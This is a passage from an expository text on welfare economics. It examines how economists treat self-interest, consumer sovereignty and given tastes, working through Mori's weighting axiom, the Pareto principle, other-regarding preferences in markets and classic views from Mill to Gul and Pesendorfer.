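The example of Anna and Ben shows what a society gives up by following the axiom. When Anna wanted Ben to have that particular good, both gained if he paid 75 and she paid 25. Counting only self-regarding benefits, Ben gains 5 and Anna loses 25. With equal weights, social welfare falls by 20, so society judges the project a mistake even though both of them want it. Society could avoid this by giving Ben more than five times Anna's weight, but it would then favour him in every other decision too.

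Mori also proposes a way to set the weights for a society where everyone cares at least slightly about everyone else and respects how others see their own lives. The table, adapted from one of Mori's examples, shows how much weight three people give to each person's self-regarding utility, measured on a fixed scale.

| | Weight on Nora | Weight on Ravi | Weight on Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 1 | 1 | 1 |
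| Ravi | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Tom | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Society | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Society's weight on each person is the geometric mean of the weights in that person's column. For Ravi, that is the cube root of 1 × 1 × 1/8, or 1/2. Mori proves that, with three or more people, this is the only method that meets three conditions. First, when a decision affects only some people, society's choice depends only on how everyone feels about those people. Second, if all individuals have the same preferences, society adopts them. Third, it makes no difference who holds which preferences.

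An ordinary average would give inconsistent weights. Nora counts Ravi and Tom equally, Ravi counts himself eight times as much as Tom, and Tom does the reverse. The average of 1, 8 and 1/8 is about 3, so Ravi would count three times as much as Tom. But the same calculation from Tom's side makes him count three times as much as Ravi. The geometric mean is 1 from either side, so the two count equally.

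If a change takes 17 from Nora and gives Ravi and Tom 16 each, Nora gains 15 by her own weights, because she values the other two as highly as herself. Ravi and Tom each gain 1 by theirs (for Ravi, −17 + 16 + 2). All three want the change, but by society's weights welfare falls by 1, so society rejects it.

Mori also raises the serious concern that society inherits people's prejudices. If many people care little about some group, its members get low weights, while someone with many friends or a large family may get a high one. This resembles Dworkin's complaint about the swimming pool. Mori suggests that if real legislatures weigh people roughly this way, the problem is a reason to have courts and a constitution that depend less directly on public opinion.

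### Keeping the Pareto principle

By contrast, Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, keep the Pareto principle and ask what it implies when people have ethical views about others. In their model, as Mori describes it, each person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding part, which depends on her own consumption, and an other-regarding part, which depends on what everyone in society consumes. They show that if social welfare rises whenever anyone's total utility rises, the other-regarding parts determine social welfare almost entirely.

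For example, in a city of a million cyclists, each might value riding without a helmet at 100 and lose 0.001 from worrying about each other cyclist who does so. If a law made everyone wear a helmet, each cyclist would lose 100 but be spared almost a million worries, worth about 1,000 in total. Everyone would prefer the law, so the Pareto principle would require society to prefer it too.

Society also cannot protect individual cyclists by choosing its weights. If it adds up people's weighted total utilities, a cyclist's own wish outweighs the others' worries only if she has more than about a hundred-thousandth of the total weight. Fewer than 100,000 people can have that much, so society overrules at least nine cyclists in ten. Under Mori's axiom, it would overrule none of them, because each person's helmet is her own affair, but it would also reject the law that all of them want.

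Eden and Piacquadio regard their result as a new justification for paternalism, because if people are paternalistic about one another's choices, a welfare function that respects their preferences must be paternalistic too. The result also applies to inequality. How much people dislike income differences among strangers tightly limits how averse to inequality the welfare function can be. An economist who keeps the Pareto principle therefore cannot freely choose how egalitarian her welfare function is and has to find out what people think.

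The Pareto principle avoids moral controversy if people are selfish. But if people have views about how others should live, applying the principle turns those views into social policy, whether or not they are wise. This is a problem for economists who use the principle to avoid moral controversy.

### What each side has to give up

Readers who think society should leave people alone in matters that affect only themselves can keep Mori's axiom. They then have to accept that society will sometimes reject what every member wants, and that a citizen's concern for the poor can affect the weights but never count as a benefit to her.

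Those who think society should never reject a unanimous wish can keep the Pareto principle. But they must then count other people's opinions when judging a person's private life, and if enough people share an opinion, it can outweigh her own. They cannot object that these opinions are intrusive without giving up preferences as the standard.

Both principles can hold if nobody is spiteful and people who care about others care only about how well those others think their own lives are going. For example, adding up the total utilities of Nora, Ravi and Tom gives Nora a weight of 3 and the two men 2.125 each. The change that all three want then counts as an improvement, and each person's life is still judged by his or her own view of it. But Nora gets more weight because the others like her, which Dworkin would not accept.

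Neither the cyclists nor Prude meets this condition. To keep both principles in a society that includes such people, an analyst would have to disregard some of their preferences, as Harsanyi and Dworkin proposed. The standard would then depend on the analyst's judgement about which preferences people are entitled to have counted, a judgement that consumer sovereignty was supposed to make unnecessary.

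## Which assumptions economists treat as essential

Many economists hold some of the four background assumptions more firmly than others, and in different ways. They would readily build a model in which people care about one another, but they would refuse to ignore any of people's preferences when judging how well off those people are, which Harsanyi and Dworkin were willing to do.

Some economists believe that an assumption describes people accurately. Others use it as a default and drop it when a problem seems to require that. An assumption can also be part of how economists define a term such as "welfare", so no behavior could refute it. The rejected offers in ultimatum experiments are strong evidence against the belief that people are self-interested. An economist who uses self-interest as a default could accept that evidence, drop the assumption for bargaining and keep it for the wheat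 market.

### Mill's abstraction and Edgeworth's first principle

In *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844), John Stuart Mill described political economy as a science that treats people only as beings who want wealth and can judge how to get it. It leaves out all their other motives except dislike of work and the desire to enjoy expensive things now, which constantly hold back the pursuit of wealth. Mill called this an "arbitrary definition of man" and compared it to the geometer's line, which has length but no breadth. He wrote that no economist was "ever so absurd as to suppose that mankind are really thus constituted".

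Mill defended the abstraction by comparing it to astronomy. Astronomers had to understand a planet's forward motion and its pull towards the sun separately before they could predict its orbit. He thought economists should likewise work out what people would do for wealth alone, and then correct the answer for other motives. He applied the method only to activities in which wealth is the main aim, so it would cover wages but presumably not gifts to a lifeboat station.

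The correction works only if motives add together without changing one another. This assumption, called separability, fails if a fine weakens a parent's sense of duty.

Francis Edgeworth sounded less cautious. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he wrote that the first principle of economics is that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". Yet in the same book he described the typical person of his time as an "impure egoist", for whom a neighbour's happiness counts for a fraction of her own. He even gave a formula. If P is one trader's own utility and Π is the other's, a sympathetic trader maximises:

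P + λΠ

Edgeworth called λ the coefficient of effective sympathy. It plays the same role as the weight *a* in the river fund.

Edgeworth used the formula to show that sympathy narrows the range of possible bargains. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide 100, and each one's own utility is the square root of the money she gets. If both are selfish, any division could be final, because one of them would resist any change. If each gives the other's utility a weight of 0.5, neither wants more than 80 for herself, so only divisions between 20 and 80 could be final. With a weight of 1, both want an equal split. Edgeworth thought that such sympathy already influenced agreements within families and might one day influence political ones.

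So his "first principle" was a starting point for calculation and not his opinion of people.

### Ignoring the other party to a trade

Alfred Marshall, whose *Principles of Economics* (1890) was the textbook for a generation of English-speaking economists, also dismissed attempts to build a science around an "economic man" free of ethical influences, according to *Walrasian Economics in Retrospect* (Bowles and Gintis, 2000). He wanted economists to study how different social groups actually behave. He also thought that people's daily work shapes their character more than anything else except perhaps religion, which contradicts the assumption of given tastes. Later economists mostly preferred the simpler "economic man".

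In 1910 Philip Wicksteed argued that the theory of markets requires only non-tuism, a much weaker assumption than selfishness. Under non-tuism, from the Latin *tu*, "you", a trader may want to benefit anyone except the person he is trading with. Wicksteed's example was Saint Paul, who made tents for a living. Paul might have worked out of love for God, the church, his friends or himself. If he ignored the interests of the people whose tents he repaired, economists could predict his prices in the same way whatever his motive.

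A shopkeeper who gives all her profits to a hospice has as much reason to charge the going price as one who spends them on holidays. The assumption of narrow self-interest excludes her. Non-tuism, the assumption that people disregard the interests of those they trade with, does not exclude her, but it does exclude a shopkeeper who undercharges a customer because he is poor.

In "Politics and the Economic Nexus", a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock relied on Wicksteed. They denied that economic theory depends on "the purely economic man", whom they considered a caricature drawn by its critics. They granted that some buyers deliberately pay more than they have to, but held that the theory is useful as long as enough trade is not like that. They reduced the assumption to the claim that the average person prefers more to less when making a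 real choice in a market.

Buchanan and Tullock then applied the same assumption to politics. They objected to theories in which people pursue private gain when they shop but the common good when they vote. Still, they expected the assumption to work less well for collective choices than for markets.

They were right to expect that, because non-tuism has no obvious equivalent in an election. A voter has no single trading partner whose interests she could ignore. Her vote mostly affects other people, and an altruistic voter's reason for voting depends almost entirely on those effects.

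Lionel Robbins went further in the 1930s by defining economics without reference to wealth or selfishness. In his definition, economists study how people use scarce means to achieve their ends. Self-interest was optional, since these people could be egoists, altruists, ascetics or, more probably, a mixture. But Robbins took their ends as given, which placed the origin of tastes outside economics.

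### Friedman's defence and Stigler's bet

In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He noted that the leaves on a tree grow as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as it could. An economist can use that assumption to predict the leaves' positions without believing that leaves try to do anything.

This defence holds only where the predictions succeed. It may justify assuming self-interest in a model of wheat prices, but not in a model of the river fund, where the prediction fails.

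Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007) argue in *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory* that a false assumption matters only if the result depends on it, so critics should examine one model at a time. Their example of a model that depends on a doubtful assumption is William Niskanen's 1971 theory of bureaucracy. Niskanen assumed that officials try to maximise their budgets, and concluded that public agencies produce more than legislators want. Without that assumption, the conclusion doesn't follow. The assumption is doubtful even for selfish officials, because the legislature controls the money and an ambitious manager may win promotion to another agency by cutting her current budget.

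By contrast, the theory of consumer demand assumes little more than that people prefer more goods to fewer, which is true of many kinds of people.

Becker did not treat selfishness as essential either. He described the heart of the economic approach as the combination of maximising behaviour, market equilibrium and stable preferences. In his 1992 Nobel lecture he called the approach a method of analysis and denied that it assumes selfish motives. He insisted on only one of the four background assumptions, given tastes.

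His co-author George Stigler did believe in self-interest. In lectures at Harvard in 1980, Stigler predicted that systematic tests would show people usually following their self-interest when it conflicts with the ethical values they profess. Amartya Sen complained in 1987 that economists made such claims with plenty of conviction but few facts.

Stigler's prediction was testable, and the evidence since then is mixed. Smokers' opposition to cigarette taxes fits it. The lost wallet results contradict it, because people were more likely to return wallets that contained money.

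Sen's second objection, which Lehtinen and Kuorikoski repeat, was that it is absurd to call self-interest a requirement of rationality, as if a generous person were making a mistake. Albert Hirschman made a broader criticism in the 1980s, arguing that the economic approach is too simple even for its traditional subjects, consumption and production. He was particularly concerned about civic spirit, which economists tended to treat as a scarce resource that societies should use sparingly. Hirschman thought it can wither from lack of use, though it can also run short if a society relies on it too heavily.

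### Why a generous shopper buys the same groceries

The theory of competitive markets requires even less than Wicksteed thought. The shopper in the first section got a utility of 250 from her best affordable basket of bread and fish.

Suppose she also cares about a neighbour, whose groceries give him a utility of 160, and adds half of this to hers. Her best basket now gives her 250 + 80 = 330. If she moved 10 of her spending from bread to fish, she would get 240 + 80 = 320. Her shopping is too small to affect prices, so the neighbour can buy the same things whatever she does, and the 80 does not change. She therefore buys what she would if she were selfish. If she envied him and subtracted half his utility, she would compare 170 with 160 and still buy the same basket.

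Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, prove this in general. They write a person's utility as:

Vᵢ(mᵢ(xᵢ), what others consume, what everyone can afford)

Here mᵢ is her "internal" utility, which depends only on her own bundle, and Vᵢ rises with mᵢ. They call such preferences separable, because other people's circumstances never change how she ranks her own bundles. (This differs from the separability of payments and moral motives.) At fixed prices, her choice of bundle changes only mᵢ in the formula, so she maximises Vᵢ by maximising mᵢ, as a selfish person does.

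Conversely, if demand changes smoothly with prices and income, anyone whose purchases never respond to other people's circumstances must have separable preferences. If everybody has separable preferences and always wants more for herself, the market has the same equilibria as a market of selfish people with the same internal utilities.

Standard models of social preferences meet these conditions. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a person who is ahead of one neighbour has utility (1 − B)mᵢ + Bmⱼ. They assume that B is below 1, so her utility rises with her own mᵢ.

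In a perfectly competitive market, even someone who cares about her baker would not buy extra bread to help him. The price of a loaf equals the cost of making one more, and the baker can sell as many as he likes at that price, so one extra purchase makes practically no difference to him. She would help him more by giving him money, but the model does not include gifts.

Economists therefore cannot tell from market behaviour whether people are selfish. Accurate predictions of wheat prices, for example, are not evidence of self-interest, because the predictions would be just as accurate if people were altruistic or envious.

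### Where the result stops

Preferences are not separable if a person wants a larger car because her neighbours have bought larger ones. Her purchases then depend on theirs.

The result also fails for public goods. A resident who gives to the river fund changes what her neighbours get, so their benefits no longer stay fixed while she chooses.

Risk creates a less obvious exception. Suppose dry and wet summers are equally likely. A farmer will have 50 in either case, while her neighbour will have 100 if the summer is dry and nothing if it is wet. At the same price, she can buy an asset that pays 50 in a dry summer or one that pays 50 in a wet summer. A selfish farmer who does not mind risk is indifferent between them. With the average weights for inequality aversion, her expected utility is 66.5 with the dry-summer asset and about 47 with the other, so she buys the asset that pays when her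 neighbour is doing well. If the neighbour prospered in wet summers instead, she would choose the wet-summer asset.

Dufwenberg and colleagues assume that firms maximise profits, but they point out that envious owners might not want this. If one person holds nearly half of a company's shares and many small shareholders hold the rest, profits affect his wealth much more than theirs. The small shareholders might vote for lower profits to keep him from getting richer.

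The assumption about contracts matters most in practice. In the standard model, contracts cover everything either party cares about, and courts enforce them for free. Bowles and Gintis observe that the model's selfish agent was therefore also "a perfect gentleman", who would not shirk at work or default on a loan merely because it suited him.

Most jobs are different because a contract cannot fully specify the work. It can set a gardener's hours, but hardly how carefully she prunes. Her employer has to rely on her fear of losing the job, her sense of fairness or her pride in the work. Social preferences can therefore affect wages and output even when many employers compete for gardeners. In the laboratory experiments on wages and effort, contracts also did not fully specify effort.

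### Efficiency without self-interest

Economists use the theory of markets to evaluate outcomes as well as predict them. The first welfare theorem is that every competitive equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no other feasible allocation would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The second is roughly the reverse, that a government can reach any efficient allocation by redistributing money and then letting people trade.

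The first theorem fails if people care about one another. In an example adapted from Dufwenberg and colleagues, Vera and Hugo have 100 units each and Lina has none. Vera and Hugo each value a unit for Lina two thirds as much as a unit for themselves, and do not care about each other. Neither will give Lina anything, because the giver would lose 1 and gain only 0.67 from each unit given. But if both gave everything, all three would be better off, because Lina would have 200, which Vera and Hugo would each value at 133.

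Lina's income is a public good for Vera and Hugo, since each benefits when the other gives to her. In 1962 Friedman used the same argument to justify government help for the poor. He wrote that people distressed by poverty are pleased when anyone relieves it, so each may wait for others to pay. Although Friedman is the best-known defender of unrealistic assumptions, he dropped the assumption of self-interest when it would have hidden a problem he cared about.

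The market outcome remains efficient in a narrower sense, because no reallocation could increase everyone's internal utility. It is inefficient only when we count people's concern for Lina.

The second theorem is more robust. Dufwenberg and colleagues show that it still holds when people care about one another's internal utility, provided that society can always share out additional resources so that everybody benefits. The usual models of altruism and inequality aversion meet this condition, but a society of two people who hate each other might not. If each loses 2 for every 1 that the other gains, throwing all their goods away is efficient, because no division of the goods would make one of them better off without hurting the other. But no redistribution of money would lead them to that outcome through trade, since each would always rather consume what he owns than throw it away.

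People may care about what others could have as well as what others do have. A childless woman might want every family to be able to afford child care, whether or not they use it. When people have such preferences about opportunities, markets are efficient at given prices only if every redistribution of income would leave someone worse off. This condition is very demanding, since it rules out any gift that would please both the giver and the recipient.

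An economist who recommends competitive markets because they are efficient therefore depends on self-interest much more than one who only predicts their prices.

### Fair-minded people in competitive markets

For a long time, laboratory markets seemed to confirm that people are selfish. From the 1950s onwards, Vernon Smith had participants trade with one another, and prices quickly approached the level that theory predicts for selfish traders.

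Competition also changes the results of ultimatum experiments. In one version, several proposers make offers to a single responder, who accepts at most one. Roth and colleagues ran it in four countries with nine competing proposers, and within a few rounds the responder was getting almost all the money. Fehr and Charness describe another version in which one proposer faces several responders, and a random draw decides who gets the offer if more than one accepts. Proposers offer much less than in the ordinary experiment, and responders reject low offers far less often.

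Fehr and Schmidt's model explains why the same people can seem fair-minded in one experiment and selfish in the other, without assuming that their preferences depend on the rules. A responder with A = 2 and B = 0.6 rejects any offer below 40 out of 100 when she is the only responder. The table shows her expected utility when a proposer offers 3 out of 100 to her and one other responder.

| | The other responder accepts | The other responder rejects |
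|---|---|---|
| She accepts | −96 | −92 |
| She rejects | −100 | 0 |

A responder can punish the proposer by rejecting the offer only if the other responder rejects it too. If he accepts, the proposer gets 97 whatever she does, and if she refuses, he gets the 3. She dislikes both outcomes but slightly prefers accepting.

The fair-minded responder accepts only if she is at least 96% sure that the other responder will. A selfish responder accepts any positive offer, so she would accept if she knew she faced one. With more competitors, she can also be more confident that at least one of them will accept. Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2009) found that such beliefs were a key reason for responders' behaviour. If two fair-minded responders trusted each other to refuse, they would both refuse, and the proposer would get nothing.

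Competition among proposers works in a similar way. A proposer who is outbid gets nothing and still ends up with less than the responder, so even a proposer who dislikes inequality will try to outbid the others.

### When a minority sets the result

Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr (2006) argued in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* that a few selfish people can determine the outcome for everyone when their behaviour gives the others a reason to act the same way. In the river fund, for example, a single free rider can make three inequality-averse residents stop giving.

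A fair-minded minority can have the opposite effect if it gives selfish people a reason to cooperate, as the fear of rejection or punishment does in ultimatum and public goods experiments. A selfish sender in the trust experiment can also look trusting. Suppose sending 10 brings back 15 from a fair-minded recipient and nothing from a selfish one. If 70% of recipients are fair-minded, a selfish sender expects to get back 10.5, so she sends the money. If 60% are, she expects only 9, so she keeps the 10. This small change in the share of fair-minded recipients changes what every selfish sender does, although the senders' preferences stay the same.

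The share of selfish people in a group is not enough to predict how the group will behave. A group in which 20% are selfish could behave almost entirely selfishly under one set of rules and almost entirely cooperatively under another. The assumption of self-interest may therefore give accurate predictions even where most people are generous, and poor ones even where most are selfish.

### Results that need each assumption

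The table summarises which of the background assumptions some well-known results rely on.

| Result | Needs | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and quantities in a competitive market | given tastes, if policy changes | self-interest, if concern for others is separable; consumer sovereignty |
| Every competitive equilibrium is efficient | self-interest, or something close to it | consumer sovereignty |
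| Nobody gives to the river fund | self-interest; goods-only utility | consumer sovereignty |
| A grant paid for by donors displaces an equal amount of gifts | goods-only utility; given tastes | self-interest; consumer sovereignty |
| Government borrowing has the same effect as taxation | given tastes | self-interest, which it contradicts |
| What a household would pay measures its benefit | consumer sovereignty | self-interest, until the analyst adds up households |

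In 1974, Robert Barro proposed the result about borrowing. Suppose the government cuts each household's taxes by 100, borrows the money, and will tax the next generation to repay it with interest. Selfish parents would spend some of the 100 and leave their children to pay. The parents in Barro's model care about their children and already plan to leave them money, so they save the whole 100 and add it to the inheritance, which covers the children's extra tax. Nobody's consumption changes, just as Rosa's and Emil's did not change when the government moved money between them.

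Barro's result, one of the most famous in macroeconomics, requires people who are not narrowly self-interested. Economists still argue about whether people behave as he assumed, and Bowles and Gintis doubt that altruism is often that complete, even within families.

### Textbooks and surveys

In practice, self-interest remains the usual starting point. In *On Economic Man*, Bensusan-Butt (1978) called economic man the "totem" of the profession. He wrote that most economists saw colleagues who attacked this figure, or tried to use another, as eccentrics, heretics "or even sociologists". He concluded that the model's weaknesses greatly outweigh its strengths, though he objected mainly to how much information and calculation it assumes.

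That description is less accurate today. Fehr and Charness's review covers three decades of mainstream research on social preferences. *The Economy*, a free introductory textbook that the CORE project published in 2017, presents altruism and reciprocity early. Still, most textbooks begin with a consumer whose utility depends on her own bundle, as Levin and Milgrom's notes do. In many macroeconomic models, a household cares only about its own consumption and leisure. Concern for others tends to appear later, as a special topic.

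In the 1980s David Colander and Arjo Klamer surveyed students at leading American graduate programmes, and about half considered the assumption of rational behaviour very important. Colander found about the same share when he repeated the survey in the early 2000s. These surveys are limited evidence of economists' beliefs about self-interest, because a student could consider rationality important and also think that most people are generous.

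In 2021 Peter Andre and Armin Falk reported the views of nearly 10,000 academic economists on research in their field. On average, the economists wanted researchers to take more risks and do work that was more multidisciplinary and more relevant to policy. These opinions concern what to study rather than what motivates people.

The forecasts in the lost-wallet study come closer to measuring such beliefs. The economists expected most wallets with money to be returned, while someone who thought people were narrowly selfish would have expected hardly any. These economists may not be typical of the profession, but their forecasts suggest that economists can use a selfish agent in their models without believing that real people are that selfish.

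### Definition, default or belief

Narrow self-interest, then, is mainly a default assumption. Stigler believed in it, but Mill, Edgeworth, Friedman and Becker all set it aside when they described actual people or when a problem required it. It can still do harm if economists forget to check whether their results depend on it. They have to explain why they add altruism to a model, but usually not why they leave it out.

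Economists defend goods-only utility less than the other assumptions, and many seem not to notice that they are assuming it. When it causes difficulties, they often redefine the goods, for example by treating fair-trade coffee as a separate good from other coffee. This works less well for motives such as shame or respect for a fair procedure, because these are not bought and sold.

The assumption of given tastes has a stronger claim to be essential, because economists want to predict the effects of policies that no government has tried. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that they cannot make such predictions from patterns in past data if the new policy would change how people behave. They need to base their predictions on something the policy leaves unchanged, which most economists take to be tastes and technology.

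But the fixed element doesn't have to be tastes. If economists knew how a subsidy changes people's motives, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes try to describe with their parameters c and m, they could treat that relationship as fixed and let tastes vary. They still have to hold something fixed, and assuming given tastes is a useful way to do that. Economists who keep the assumption need not believe that character never changes.

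Many economists treat consumer sovereignty as a definition of welfare. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this view in the 2000s in their essay *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argued that economics is about choices, so evidence from brain scans or questionnaires about happiness can neither confirm nor refute its models. When they say a policy improves a person's welfare, they mean that she would choose it, not that it would make her happier. They saw little reason for economists to act as therapists and help people want better things. Behavioural welfare economists, by contrast, treat choice as a default measure of a person's welfare and look for situations in which that measure needs correcting.

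Under Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, evidence that people choose badly cannot count against consumer sovereignty, but the principle also becomes less useful for giving advice. If "better off" only means "has what she would choose", the fact that a tax makes people better off does not by itself give a government a reason to adopt it. The government also has to think that people should get what they would choose, which no definition can establish.
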